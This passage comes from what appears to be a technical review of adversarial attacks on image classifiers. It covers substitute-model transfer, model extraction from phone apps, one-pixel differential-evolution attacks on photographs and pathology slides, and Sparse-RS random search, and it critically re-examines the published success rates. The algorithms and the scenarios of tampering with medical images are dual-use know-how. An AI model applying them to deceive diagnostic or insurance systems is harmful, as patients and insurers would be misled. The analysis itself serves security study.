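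Some defences that hide a model's gradients do not stop this attack. Defensive distillation, for example, protected a digit classifier from a dense attack that used the classifier's own gradients, but the same attack worked when the researchers computed the gradients on an ordinary substitute. Training the target on strongly altered digits was more effective. A classifier trained on digits with every pixel shifted by 0.3 mislabelled only 1.31% of digits that the substitute attack had altered by the same amount.

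### Which method produced the headline rates

Once the attacker has a substitute, any white-box method can produce the altered images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes two. One is JSMA, the saliency-map attack on a few pixels. The other is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced earlier:

change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

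The loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct label, and ε sets the size of the change. The method shifts every pixel with a non-zero gradient up or down by ε, so the L0 count can be as high as 784, the whole image. The MetaMind, Amazon and Google rates all come from this method with ε at 0.3, about 77 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image file.

To avoid sending more queries to MetaMind, the researchers measured how well JSMA's edits transfer to a digit classifier they trained themselves. They made JSMA continue past the first wrong label until it had changed a set share of the pixels, because further changes make transfer more likely. When it changed 7.14% of the pixels, or 56 of 784, the target mislabelled an average of 14.70% of the digits. At 28.57%, or 224 pixels, the average was 55.53%. These rates count any wrong label. With the target's own weights, JSMA had needed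 to change only about 32 pixels on average to produce a label the attacker chose.

Papernot and colleagues conclude that the two methods transfer about equally well, but they compare them at the same total change. Shifting every pixel by 0.4 is the same total change as shifting 40% of the pixels, about 314 in a digit image, by 1. An attacker who can change only a few dozen pixels should expect a result closer to the 14.70%.

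### Why an edit to a few pixels may not transfer

Dense attacks can succeed despite many differences between the copy and the target. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the two models' gradients pixel by pixel. The signs were correlated, and they agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is. The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's sign at each pixel, so it can succeed when the signs match at enough pixels.

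A sparse attack's success on the target also depends on whether the substitute is most sensitive to the same pixels. Suppose the substitute and the target both label a ten-pixel image correctly with a margin of 2. Darkening pixel 1 lowers the substitute's margin at a rate of 6, and darkening any other pixel lowers it at a rate of 1. The target has the same rates, except that its sensitive pixel is pixel 7. Darkening all ten pixels by 0.2 lowers both margins by 0.2 × (6 + 9) = 3, so both models mislabel the image. Darkening only pixel 1 by 0.5 lowers the substitute's margin by 3 but the target's by only 0.5, so the target still labels the image correctly.

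*Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem as overfitting. Earlier sparse attacks chose pixels from one model's gradients on one image, so their edits exploited details specific to that model. Many also stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong label, so the edits barely fooled even the model under attack. GreedyFool, a white-box attack that adds influential pixels one after another, fooled the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 on every image by changing an average of 0.11% of the pixels. The same edits fooled another classifier, ResNet-50, on 2.16% of images. When GreedyFool kept adding pixels until Inception-v3 was wrong by a wide margin, it changed 0.67% of the pixels and the edits fooled ResNet-50 on 15.09% of images.

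### Training a network to make sparse edits

He and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting by learning from many images at once. Their method, TSAA, trains a generator, a neural network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. Like Sparse-PGD, the generator combines a proposed change for every pixel with a mask that selects which changes to apply. Training adjusts both to minimise this quantity:

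total loss = adversarial loss + λₛ × number of ones in the mask + λ_q × rounding error

The adversarial loss is high while the source model, which the attacker holds, still gives the correct label. The second term penalises every selected pixel. The mask's values start between 0 and 1, and without the third term, rounding them could make the attack fail. He and colleagues trained the generator on the whole ImageNet training set. It then produced each altered image in about 6 milliseconds, without querying the target.

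The table shows the results with Inception-v3 as the source model and no limit on how much a selected pixel could change. The last three columns show how often the altered images fooled classifiers that were not used to make them.

| Method | Pixels changed, on average | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 0.56% | 56.50% | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
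| SparseFool, stronger setting | 0.52% | 100.00% | 11.76% | 24.50% | 6.96% |
| GreedyFool, stronger setting | 0.67% | 100.00% | 15.09% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
| TSAA | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |

For Inception-v3's 299 × 299 images, 0.46% is about 411 pixels. TSAA fooled its source model less often than it fooled ResNet-50 or VGG16, which suggests it had learned weaknesses that several networks share. He and colleagues also trained a separate generator for each test image. These generators fooled Inception-v3 on 87.07% of images but ResNet-50 on only 43.97%, which supports the team's explanation that edits fitted to a single image overfit.

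Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. With ResNet-50 as the source, TSAA fooled Inception-v3 on 25.90% of images, slightly less than two of the older attacks. Targeted attacks mostly failed. Other models gave the attacker's chosen label to at most 0.40% of the altered images when that label was "vulture", and to at most 10.38% when it was "bubble". A substitute may therefore help an attacker who will accept any wrong label, but it is much less useful to one who needs a particular wrong label.

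Limiting the size of each change also made sparse attacks less effective. When each colour value could change by at most 10 levels out of 255, TSAA had to change 14.47% of the pixels to fool ResNet-50 on 45.32% of images. Two dense generators with the same limit fooled it on 82.42% and 88.96% of images. TSAA reached 86.84% only when it changed 39.26% of the pixels.

### Controlling how many pixels change

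In generators like TSAA, the attacker sets the penalty on selected pixels before training and learns only afterwards how many pixels the generator changes. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, adjust the penalty during training instead. After each pass through the training images, their method compares the average share of pixels changed, ρ, with the desired share, ρ*:

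e = (ρ − ρ*) / ρ*

v_new = (1 − c) × v + κ × e

λ_new = max(0, λ + v_new)

If the target is 10% and the generator changes 15%, e is 0.5 and pushes the penalty λ up. If it changes 5%, e is −0.5 and pushes λ down. The term v carries over part of the previous adjustment, *c* controls how quickly that part fades, and κ sets the overall scale.

Song and Jung argue that a fixed penalty makes the generator discard useful pixels and never recover them. With feedback, the penalty decreases once the generator changes too few pixels, and the transfer rate rises as the generator adds pixels back.

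They used ResNet-50 as the source and tested ten other ImageNet classifiers. Five were convolutional networks like ResNet-50, and five were Transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The table includes GPG, a newer generator that learns from gradient-based perturbations, and the stronger transfer results of Sparse-PGD. The last column shows the average success rate across all ten classifiers, where an attack counts as successful only if it changed no more than 10% of the image's pixels.

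| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | All ten, strict 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 18.78% | 6.85% | 12.82% |
| Sparse-PGD | 20.27% | 6.93% | 13.60% |
| TSAA | 25.23% | 7.48% | 6.41% |
| TSAA with feedback | 40.83% | 12.65% | 15.72% |
| GPG | 32.99% | 9.08% | 7.95% |
| GPG with feedback | 42.09% | 13.45% | 13.74% |

PGD₀ and Sparse-PGD fooled ResNet-50 itself on nearly every image, so their low transfer rates do not come from a failure to attack the source model. The strict limit lowers the generators' rates because a generator controls only the average number of changed pixels. Without feedback, more than 60% of the perturbations from TSAA and GPG changed over 10% of the image's pixels. An attacker with a fixed pixel limit for each image would have done better with PGD₀ or Sparse-PGD than with TSAA or GPG in their original form.

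The averages combine very different results for different targets. TSAA with feedback fooled Wide ResNet-50, a close relative of the source, on 75.33% of images, but Inception-v3 on only 11.92% and the Transformer Swin-Tiny on 7.48%. Feedback barely changed the results of a third generator, which is allowed to alter only regions important to the source model. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether the copy resembles the target, which an attacker with only label access may not be able to tell.

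These perturbations are also only loosely sparse. Ten per cent of a 224 × 224 image is about 5,018 pixels, and Song and Jung allowed each colour value to change by at most 10 levels. The main experiment by He and colleagues altered a few hundred pixels, with no limit on how much each could change, which is closer to a typical sparse attack. Both groups used publicly known architectures and ImageNet images, so neither tested transfer to a company's private classifier with its own classes and training photographs.

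### Public models and models inside phone apps

An attacker may not need to train a substitute if the developer started from a public model. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting models stored on users' devices, lists three ways app developers obtain a model: training one from scratch, retraining a public model from a library such as TensorFlow Hub, or using a public model as it is. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) reports that developers commonly retrain public models because training from scratch is expensive, and that the same model may appear in several apps.

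If a deployed classifier is a public model used unchanged, anyone who identifies the model has white-box access. If it has been retrained, the attacker has to rely on adversarial examples transferring from the public version. Transfer is probably easier because the two models share an architecture and much of their training history. The results of Song and Jung and of He and colleagues don't show how much easier, because both groups tested separate classifiers rather than retrained versions of their source models.

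*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on AI models in phones, treats attacks based on this similarity as a separate category. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes one such attack framework, which compares the models in Android apps with those on TensorFlow Hub and uses the match to prepare adversarial images.

Phone apps can also expose a company's own model, because an app that classifies images without an internet connection has to store the model on the phone. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, and most of the 602 had more than 10 million installations.

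Encryption often gave limited protection, since an app has to decrypt its model before using it. Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that they could extract models from 66% of the apps that protected them. In their introduction, they give another count, of 18 distinct models affecting 347 apps, or 43% of the apps with protected models. One extracted model could expose many apps because app makers often license the same software from a specialist supplier. The models' uses included recognising faces, reading identity and bank cards, and checking that a camera is looking at a live person.

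The survey covered popular and recently updated apps in 2020, so its percentages may not describe today's apps. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files and related data files from Apple's operating systems and devices, and found that 368 (32%) exposed learned parameters without encryption. These belonged to Apple's own system software, not third-party apps, and many performed tasks unrelated to images, such as filtering text messages. The collection also included duplicate models, since Apple often ships identical files on different devices.

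A model taken from a phone gives an attacker better information than a substitute trained on labels, because it is the target itself. It may still be hard to use, because developers often convert models to compact formats designed for prediction. Huang and colleagues list reconstructing usable gradients as a separate line of research. If the company runs a different version on its servers, the phone model is only a substitute for that version.

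The attacker also has to get the altered image into the app. Huang and colleagues note that the person using a phone normally controls what its model receives, and that the app's own code resizes and normalises the image before the model classifies it. An attacker can therefore choose the picture or scene that an app on their own phone classifies, but to deceive an app on another person's phone, they need that person to open the altered picture in the app or point the camera at an altered object. The review concludes that many attacks on phone models rest on strong assumptions about deployment.

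## One pixel found from probability scores: small photographs and pathology slides

An attacker who can read a classifier's probabilities (score access) needs neither its weights nor a copy of the model. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used score access to change the labels of small photographs by altering one pixel. Other researchers later tried the method on images of breast tissue. The best-known success rates, 68% for photographs and 91% for tissue, both depend heavily on which images the researchers counted.

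### How differential evolution finds a pixel

Five numbers describe a one-pixel edit: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue levels. A 32 × 32 photograph has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are more than 17 billion possible edits. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones.

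The search starts with 400 random edits. The attacker applies each one to a fresh copy of the photograph and reads the model's probability for the target class. The algorithm then makes 400 new candidates with this formula:

new candidate = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

Here a, b and c are three different candidates from the current population, picked at random. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the attacker wants the label "dog". The calculation for one new candidate might look like this:

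| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| b | 14 | 8 | 250 | 100 | 30 |
| c | 6 | 12 | 150 | 60 | 110 |
| b − c | 8 | −4 | 100 | 40 | −80 |
| New candidate | 14 | 18 | 250 | 60 | 50 |

The new candidate is a reddish pixel in column 14, row 18. The algorithm compares it with one existing candidate, say a pale blue pixel elsewhere that gives "dog" a probability of 0.12. If the reddish pixel gives "dog" a probability of 0.31, it replaces the blue one, but if it gives 0.10, the algorithm discards it. The algorithm then compares each of the other 399 new candidates with a different member of the population in the same way, which completes one generation.

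Early in the search the candidates are scattered, so b − c is large and new candidates land far from old ones. As the surviving candidates gather around a few effective pixels, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments. Because each new candidate can replace only one old one, copies of a single good edit don't immediately fill the population, and the search continues to test several parts of the image.

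Unlike a gradient, differential evolution measures what each full-sized edit does. It also works on models that have no usable gradient.

The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the target class passes a set probability, which was 90% in the main experiment. The first population takes 400 evaluations of the model and each generation takes another 400, so the search takes at most 400 + 100 × 400 = 40,400 evaluations per target class. Su and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes for each photograph in that experiment, which raises the maximum to 363,600 per photograph. They report lower averages, between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations, for three networks that classify small photographs. They ran the networks on their own computers, but against an online service each evaluation would be a query. Later score-based attacks were designed to use fewer queries.

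### Why the success rate ranges from 16% to 68%

Su and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of images. In the table, any wrong label counts as a success, and confidence is the probability the network gave to that label.

| Images | Networks | Success rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 | Three | 63.53% to 71.66% (average 67.97%) | 74.03% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | Three, slightly modified and retrained | 22.60% to 35.20% (average 29.73%) | 56.74% |
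| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.04% | 22.91% |

The 67.97% comes from a version of CIFAR-10 on the data-science competition site Kaggle. Its test set has 300,000 images, and Su and colleagues noticed that some were duplicates and that others had been rotated, clipped or blurred, or had scattered bad pixels. They argue that these flaws make the set more like images used in practice. The flaws probably also make the attack easier, because a network tends to classify damaged images with less confidence, so a smaller change to the image is enough to change the label.

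The researchers also kept images that the networks misclassified, and treated each network's original prediction as the true label. An edit that corrected a wrong label could therefore count as a successful attack.

On the original CIFAR-10 they attacked only photographs that the network had classified correctly, and the average success rate fell by more than half. They had also modified and retrained the networks, so the choice of images may not explain the whole drop. Confidence fell too, partly because the search on these images stopped as soon as the target class overtook the original class, whereas on the Kaggle images it continued until the target class reached 90%. In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), Vargas and Su also ignored images that the network already misclassified.

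The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives a headline figure of 70.97%, with an average confidence of 97.47%, from an earlier version of the work.

An attacker who needs one particular wrong label is much less likely to succeed. On the original CIFAR-10, only 3.41% to 5.63% of targeted attempts succeeded. Similar classes were easier to confuse, so the attack could often get a cat labeled as a dog but hardly ever as a car. In the same paper's comparison, an earlier attack that changed about 30 pixels fooled two of the networks on 98% of images, while changing one pixel fooled them on 35.20% and 31.40%.

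Su and colleagues also tried random one-pixel edits on the Kaggle images. These fooled the three networks on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of images, so on the first two, vulnerable pixels were common enough to find by chance. It is unclear how many random edits were tried, because the paper describes the test both as 100 random edits per image and as 80,000 evaluations.

The ImageNet result differs from the others in several ways. AlexNet takes 227 × 227 pixels, about 50 times as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph has, so one pixel is a much smaller share of the input. The researchers did not lengthen the search to account for this, and a longer one might have found more vulnerable pixels. The low confidence also reflects the method, since this search was designed to lower the probability of the correct class rather than raise that of a chosen one.

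AlexNet dates from 2012 and labelled only 57.3% of ImageNet test images correctly, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would work on a more accurate network. The sample was also small. Su and colleagues describe 105 images in one version of *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) and 150 in another, so the rate amounts to roughly 17 or 24 successes.

The researchers converted the ImageNet photographs to a lossless format and resized them before editing the pixel. The edit therefore went straight into the model input, as it did with the small photographs.

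### Newer models and a few more pixels

*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) describes a similar search against six more recent models. Two, ResNet-50 and VAN-base, were ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The other four were multimodal, meaning here that they compare an image with written descriptions. To classify a photograph with these four, the researchers supplied a caption for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as "a photo of" followed by the class name, and took the class whose caption matched best.

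The attacks changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels. Some could change pixels anywhere in the image, while others were limited to a row, column, diagonal or square patch. For each model, the tests used 100 correctly classified images and allowed up to 30,000 queries per image. The table shows how often the best attack with up to 16 pixels produced a label the attacker had chosen.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best targeted success rate | Most effective arrangement at 16 pixels |
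|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | Multimodal | 54.42% | 74% | Square patch |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Multimodal | 56.01% | 68% | Scattered |
| GroupViT | Multimodal | 31.87% | Over 55% | Scattered |
| AltCLIP | Multimodal | 69.93% | Almost 50% | Square patch |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary classifier | 80.87% | Up to 45% | Scattered |
| VAN-base | Ordinary classifier | 80.22% | 25% | Scattered |

When any wrong label counted as a success, a 4 × 4 patch fooled ALIGN on 99% of images. Random patches of the same size fooled it on 85%, so the evolutionary search added fairly little. All four multimodal models did worse than ResNet-50, a design from 2015, so being newer didn't protect them.

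Botocan and colleagues suspect training is the reason. The ordinary classifiers learned features for exactly these 1,000 classes, while the multimodal models learned to match images with text in general. The multimodal models were also less accurate on unaltered photographs, which suggests their margins were often small already.

The researchers also suggest that the models' architectures explain the patterns. Three of the multimodal models use Transformers, in which scattered pixels can disturb many patches at once. ALIGN uses a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters, and attacks on it improved most sharply when the altered square grew from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not vary filter size or patch size alone.

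Like Su and colleagues on ImageNet, they edited images after preprocessing, so that differences in resizing would not affect the comparison between models. Their rates therefore apply to an attacker who can submit the exact array.

### A review of 32 studies

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) assessed 32 studies published between 2017 and 2026. It rated the methods of most studies as strong but found the range of tests narrow. Most studies used little variety of data, often MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only four were rated "high" for diversity. It classed 28 studies as reproducible, but only two came with a full code repository.

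Almost all the target models were convolutional networks, and none of the 32 studies measured whether a Transformer's division of the image into patches protects it against a one-pixel edit. The reviewers therefore decline to say whether newer designs are more or less vulnerable. They also warn against ranking attacks by their published success rates, because the studies used different images, networks and definitions of success.

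Morshed and colleagues conclude in their review that the one-pixel attack is more a tool for studying how models fail than a practical danger. Most experiments put an exact value into an exact position in the model's input, but sensor noise, compression or a filter that removes isolated pixels can undo such an edit. The review's abstract is much less cautious, describing a single pixel as able to "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification" in fields from medicine to driving.

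The review also has weaknesses. The reviewers report removing 3,647 duplicates from 3,929 search results, but 3,113 of the results came from a single database, and the other two databases could have duplicated at most 816 of those records. Their summary table also pairs the 91% success rate for pathology with 4,620 images, the size of a later experiment with much lower success, and describes the colour slides as greyscale. The original papers are a better source for the pathology figures.

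### The attack on a breast-cancer detector

Pathologists judge how fast a breast tumour is growing partly by counting cells that are dividing, or in mitosis. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a public IBM classifier that detects these cells. The classifier takes a 64 × 64 colour tile cut from a scanned slide and returns a score between 0 (normal) and 1 (mitosis). The tiles came from TUPAC16, a set of 500 scanned slides released by the organisers of a 2016 competition.

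The researchers ran the classifier themselves and used only the scores it returned. They excluded uncertain cases by keeping only mitosis tiles that scored at least 0.9 and normal tiles that scored at most 0.1. Their version of differential evolution had 200 candidates and built each new one from the best edit found so far rather than a random one. A limit of 100 generations capped the search at 20,200 evaluations per tile. Searches averaged about 40 generations, or some 8,000 to 9,000 evaluations.

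An attack succeeded if it moved the score across 0.5. The published success rates, 91% for hiding a mitosis and 84% for faking one, leave out every search that stopped after the first 200 random edits. The software stops when the candidates' scores are almost identical, so in these cases none of the random edits had changed the score much. Korpihalkola and colleagues describe these searches as failures, and lowering the stopping threshold didn't produce more successes. The rates in the last row of the table include these searches.

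| | Mitosis to normal | Normal to mitosis |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that stopped immediately | 1,594 | 80,520 |
| Searches that continued | 3,749 | 205 |
| Scores moved across 0.5 | 3,407 | 173 |
| Success rate among continued searches | 91% | 84% |
| Success rate among all tiles | 64% | 0.2% |

The attack therefore hid a dividing cell in nearly two-thirds of the mitosis tiles, which is a serious weakness in the classifier, but it almost never made the classifier report one in a normal tile. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate mitosis with large dark blobs, which a single pixel cannot imitate. The attack pushed only 895 mitosis tiles, or 17% of the total, below a score of 0.05, and it pushed no normal tile above 0.95.

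The researchers describe the result as reversing a diagnosis by changing one pixel of a whole-slide image, but their experiment changed the score of one tile at a time. The tumour's growth score depends on how many dividing cells the software or the pathologist finds across a slide's many tiles. To lower a count from ten to two, an attacker would have to hide eight cells, with a separate search and pixel for each tile.

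### Making the pixel harder to see

The pixels that worked best were conspicuous against the red-brown tissue. When the goal was to hide a mitosis, the search produced pure yellow (full red and green, no blue) in 2,214 attacks, pure white in 122, and slightly different yellows in the rest. Korpihalkola and colleagues acknowledge that people could easily spot these dots, but point out that an attacker could insert one just before the analysis, after people have looked at the image.

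In a follow-up, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, made the search favour colours close to the surroundings. To hide a mitosis, it minimised this quantity:

cost = 0.6 × mitosis score + 0.4 × colour difference

The colour difference is between the altered pixel and the average of its eight neighbours. It is the square root of the mean squared difference across red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 1.

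Suppose the neighbours average 0.6 red, 0.35 green and 0.5 blue. The colour difference is about 0.53 for pure yellow and about 0.31 for a brown with 0.4 red, 0.4 green and no blue. If the yellow pixel lowers the mitosis score to 0.05 and the brown one lowers it to 0.10, their costs are 0.24 and 0.18, so the search chooses brown. The most successful pixels in the experiment were browns of about this shade.

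The formula also shows why making the pixel blend in weakens the attack. A yellow pixel that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.60 has a cost of 0.57, the same as an invisible pixel that leaves the score at 0.95. The search therefore gains nothing from the yellow pixel's partial progress.

Most of the 1,771 attempts to hide a mitosis failed. The median score after the attack was 0.94, and between 10% and 20% of the tiles fell below 0.5, compared with 64% in the first experiment. The colour rule may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also used more candidates, fewer generations and starting colours close to the surrounding ones. All 2,849 attempts to fake a mitosis failed, and the highest score was 0.43.

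The follow-up did not test whether people notice the new pixels. It assumed that a colour closer to the neighbours' average is harder to see, and its example images have the altered pixel circled. Software may detect the pixel even if people miss it. Morshed and colleagues list a study in which an anomaly detector caught every one-pixel attack on images from the same dataset, although it also raised false alarms over harmless artefacts.

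### Who could alter a slide image

A laboratory technician scans the glass slide, the scanner saves a large image file to a server, and software cuts that file into tiles for the classifier. People who could change the image along the way include laboratory staff, server administrators, employees of the software supplier, and an intruder who has taken over one of their accounts. A patient or anyone else outside the system normally cannot change it.

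Both experiments change the pixel in a finished 64 × 64 tile, so an attacker would need privileged access to the images after the software has cut the slide into tiles. Someone who can edit only the stored slide would have to change the pixel there and rely on the change reaching the tile intact.

The attacker also needs thousands of scores per tile. If the hospital used a public model such as IBM's, they could get these without querying the hospital's system, but they would also have the weights and could use gradients. With a private model, they would need an account that allows heavy use without attracting attention.

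An insider with this much access has easier options. They could paste normal tissue over the dividing cells, swap in another patient's slide or, if they can reach the results, change the reported score. None of these requires a search, and all work in both directions and against any classifier.

A one-pixel edit has an advantage only for an attacker who can write to the image files but not to the results, and who wants the file to keep showing the right patient's tissue if anyone checks. A single odd pixel might also pass for a scanner fault. But a pathologist who examines the tile will still see the dividing cell, so the edit does most harm where nobody reviews the images the software has cleared. Korpihalkola and colleagues say that experts should interpret the output of such classifiers, and that a disagreement between expert and software would at least waste time.

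The motives they suggest are ransom, harm to a particular patient and damage to public trust in automated diagnosis. An extortionist who has broken into a hospital's systems can already lock or delete its files, which takes less work than altering individual tiles. Someone who wants to harm one patient without leaving an obvious trace has more reason to use a subtle edit.

### Billing as a motive

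*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes how competing financial interests in health care could motivate an attack that requires no break-in. Insurers pay providers according to the diagnoses and procedures they report. If an insurer used a classifier to check the supporting images, a dishonest provider would profit from an image that the classifier mistook for disease. The provider already holds the file and is entitled to submit it, but cannot change the insurer's software or its results. Altering the image therefore makes more sense for the provider than for a hospital insider.

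The provider could commit the fraud without an adversarial example by submitting a sick patient's image under a healthy patient's name. An insurer might catch the swap by comparing the image with the patient's earlier scans. An edited image would match those scans, but a doctor who audited it would see healthy tissue. The provider would also need the insurer's scores, or a close copy of its model, to find an edit that works.

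Billing fraud also depends on the harder attack, which is making healthy tissue look diseased. In the pathology experiments, changing one pixel achieved this on 173 of 80,725 tiles, and on none of 2,849 when the pixel's colour had to blend in. A provider who controls the whole file has no reason to stop at one pixel and could change every pixel slightly, which would be harder to see than a yellow dot.

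## Queries in place of gradients: random search and label-only attacks on ImageNet classifiers

The one-pixel search by Su and colleagues could take 40,400 evaluations of the model per target label, on photographs of only 32 × 32 pixels. Sparse-RS, a simpler random search by Croce and colleagues, changed the labels of nearly all the ImageNet photographs they tested by altering 50 of 50,176 pixels, with at most 10,000 queries per photograph. It also did better than several attacks that had access to the model's gradients. More recent attacks come close to that result using only the model's predicted labels, without its scores.

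### How Sparse-RS searches

The attacker needs score access and sets a limit, *k*, on the number of altered pixels. The search has five steps:

1. Pick *k* pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour (each channel fully on or off).
2. Submit the image and compute the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival.
3. Restore some of the altered pixels to their original colours, and give the same number of other pixels random extreme colours.
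4. Submit the new image. Keep the swap if the margin has shrunk, and undo it if not.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin falls below zero or the queries run out.

The made-up example below shows one swap with *k* set at 4, on a photograph of a teapot.

| | Altered pixels (column, row) | "Teapot" score | Highest rival score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (12, 40) red; (130, 61) blue; (97, 155) white; (201, 18) black | 7.1 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
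| After | (12, 40) red; (130, 61) blue; (88, 143) yellow; (54, 210) green | 6.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

The swap halves the margin to 0.6, so the attacker keeps the new pixels. If the next swap gives a margin of 0.9, the attacker discards it, returns to the set that gave 0.6, and tries a different swap. The attacker can't tell from the scores which of the two new pixels helped, but the search doesn't require that information.

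The swaps get smaller as the search goes on. With *k* at 50, the attacker might exchange 15 pixels at a time early on and only one near the end. Large swaps explore many combinations quickly, but once most of the 50 pixels are useful, a large swap is likely to remove more useful pixels than it adds. The number of altered pixels stays at *k* throughout. The colours are always extreme because Croce and colleagues expected larger changes to reach a wrong label sooner.

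They also worked out why the attacker does not have to test every pixel. Their analysis uses a simple model whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose score is a weighted sum of them. Finding the best 50 of 150,528 inputs by measuring each one would take about 150,000 queries. But an attacker can often succeed with any *k* inputs from among the *m* most useful, and the average number of queries needed to find such a set is less than:

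(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

Here d is the number of inputs. With d = 150,528, k = 50 and m = 5,000, the formula gives about 9,000 queries. It assumes that the attacker swaps one input at a time. For neural networks it is only approximate, and it holds only close to the original image, where the network behaves much like a weighted sum. Changing pixels to extreme colours may move the image outside that region.

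### Fifty pixels, with and without the weights

Croce and colleagues attacked two standard ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 500 photographs already resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The table gives the robust error, which is the share of all tested images that the classifier mislabels after the attack, including those it mislabeled without one. For example, if a classifier mislabels 25 of 100 images before the attack and the attack changes the label of 72 of the other 75, the attack's success rate is 96% and the robust error is 97%.

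| Attack (50 pixels, any wrong label) | What the attacker has | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | Scores, 10,000 queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD₀ | Weights | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | Scores, 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | Scores, 10,000 queries | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| JSMA variant with estimated gradients | Scores, 10,000 queries | 49.6% | 44.8% |
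| JSMA variant | Weights | 42.6% | 39.6% |

The JSMA variant ranks single pixels by the gradient of the classifier's loss, without the original algorithm's slow search over pairs.

CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, is a more methodical way to use scores. The attacker first tries each pixel in each of the eight extreme colours, one edit at a time, which takes 8 × 50,176 = 401,408 queries. The attacker then ranks the edits by how far each one moved the decision and combines edits drawn at random from the best *N*. The edit ranked *i* has this chance of selection at each draw:

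P = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N at 100, the top edit has a 1.99% chance of being drawn and the hundredth has a 0.01% chance. The attacker starts with combinations of two edits and tries larger ones until the label changes. The ranking comes from testing each edit alone, so it doesn't measure how edits work together. Sparse-RS tests complete sets of 50 edits, so every score includes their combined effect. Because CornerSearch was slow, Croce and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 images.

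Croce and Hein also tried to hide the altered pixels by letting each one become only slightly lighter or darker, with a limit that depends on how much the image varies around it. A pixel cannot change if its neighbours along its row or column have the same colour, as in a clear sky or along a straight edge. This attack fooled ordinary classifiers on 50–70% of images, but it needed many more pixels. In one photograph it changed 2.7% of the pixels, while the unrestricted attack changed 0.04%, all plainly visible.

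### Why gradients helped less

A dense attack can improve a perturbation in many small steps, and the gradient gives a good direction for each one. A sparse attack also has to choose which pixels to change, and it can't move gradually from one set of pixels to another. PGD₀ keeps only the 50 largest changes after each gradient step, so it can lose much of what the step achieved. Croce and colleagues note that the dense version of this attack gives reliable estimates of robustness, and they attribute the sparse version's poor results to the discrete choice of pixels.

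The JSMA results support this explanation. The variant did better with gradients estimated from scores than with exact ones, so its weakness was how it used gradients to choose pixels, not how accurate the gradients were. PGD₀, however, lost more than 25 percentage points on both classifiers with estimated gradients.

Gradients were also more useful in other tests. When the limit was 50 single colour values instead of 50 pixels, the best white-box attack produced robust errors of 89.6% and 87.2%, close to the 92.8% and 88.8% of Sparse-RS. The white-box attack did better than Sparse-RS when the altered pixels had to form a square patch. With a 40 × 40 patch and a label chosen in advance, it succeeded on 99.4% of images for VGG-16 and 94.8% for ResNet-50, while the patch version of Sparse-RS succeeded on 72.7% and 55.6%, even with 50,000 queries. The attacker has to choose only one position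 for a patch but 4,800 colour values, which gradients are well suited to adjusting.

Better gradient methods have also appeared since. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested one called σ-zero, which fooled ResNet-50 on every image while changing at most 0.1% of the colour values (about 150, the number in 50 pixels). Having the weights never puts an attacker at a disadvantage, because they can still run Sparse-RS on their own computer as often as they like.

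### Using fewer queries

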